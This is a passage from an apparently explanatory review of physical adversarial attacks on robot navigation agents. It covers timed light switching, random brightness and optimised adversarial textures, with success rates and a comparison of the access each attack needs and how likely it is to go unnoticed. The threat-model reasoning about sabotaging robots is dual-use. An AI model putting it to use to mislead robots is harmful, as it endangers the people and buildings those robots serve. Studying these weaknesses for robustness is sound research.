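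In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues ran SPOC on 200 object searches at each of 21 brightness levels, from zero to twice the simulator's standard unit. The success rate varied by almost ten percentage points, with no trend. With 200 episodes per level, each rate has a margin of error of about seven points, so much of that variation could be chance. The success rate didn't collapse at zero brightness, which implies that the agent can still see with this light off.

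Switching the light had a larger effect than constant light, but the best results required an unlimited number of switches. With at most three, the attack on SPOC's object searches succeeded in 65.09% of cases, not far above the 60.38% for constant light. In this task, the number of switches mattered more than their timing. Switching as often as in the unlimited attack, but at random moments, succeeded in 85.85% of cases, only about ten points below well-timed switching. Timing mattered much more for FLaRe on Fetch, where random switching succeeded in 74.31% of cases and well-timed switching in 93.58%. A single well-timed switch was enough for 84.40%.

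That last result is the most worrying for a real building, because anyone can flip a switch once. Choosing the right moment is harder, because the attacker has to know the robot's position, heading and goal location, and preview how the robot would respond under both lighting conditions. A person standing by the switch would need a working copy of the agent and a model of the building to do this.

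Newer agents vary widely in how well they navigate in poor light. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) darkened the camera images of seven agents unevenly, as if the light came from one side of the room. Dim, noisy images lowered the success rates of two camera-only agents, NaVid and PSL, by about 29 and 31 percentage points. The success rate of VLFM, which also uses depth, changed by no more than a couple of points in low light. The darkening was not optimised to cause failure, so an attacker might do more harm. In a small test on a real robot, a camera-only agent failed with dim, noisy images, while one with depth reached its goal in 50 steps instead of 25. Training on damaged images reduced this to 42 steps.

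### Are optimised textures too strange to matter?

Li and colleagues chose lighting partly because they consider optimised textures too unlike ordinary homes to have much practical relevance. This is a fair argument about accidental failures, since dim rooms and suitcases test everyday reliability better than sofas with adversarial textures do. But by the same standard, the most relevant lighting results are those for one random brightness, which made the agents fail 12% to 24% of their otherwise successful episodes in five of the six tests. The higher figures depend on someone choosing the brightness for each episode after repeated trials, or switching the light whenever it would mislead the robot, and lights controlled in these ways are about as rare as adversarial sofas.

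A saboteur can add a strange pattern deliberately, so the main question is whether anyone would notice the change. Ordinary objects have a clear advantage, since few people would question a suitcase or a yoga ball. Optimised patterns may be less conspicuous in a home than they look in a paper, because many homes contain patterned cushions, posters and children's drawings. However, Chen and colleagues' patch failed when it was nearly invisible.

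The two attacks also require different access. Making an adversarial texture usually requires the agent's weights, but the attacker can leave once it is in place. The switching attack doesn't require the weights, but it needs live information about the robot throughout the episode. An attacker who has downloaded the same public model that the robot uses could therefore find a textured sofa more practical, even though it looks strange.
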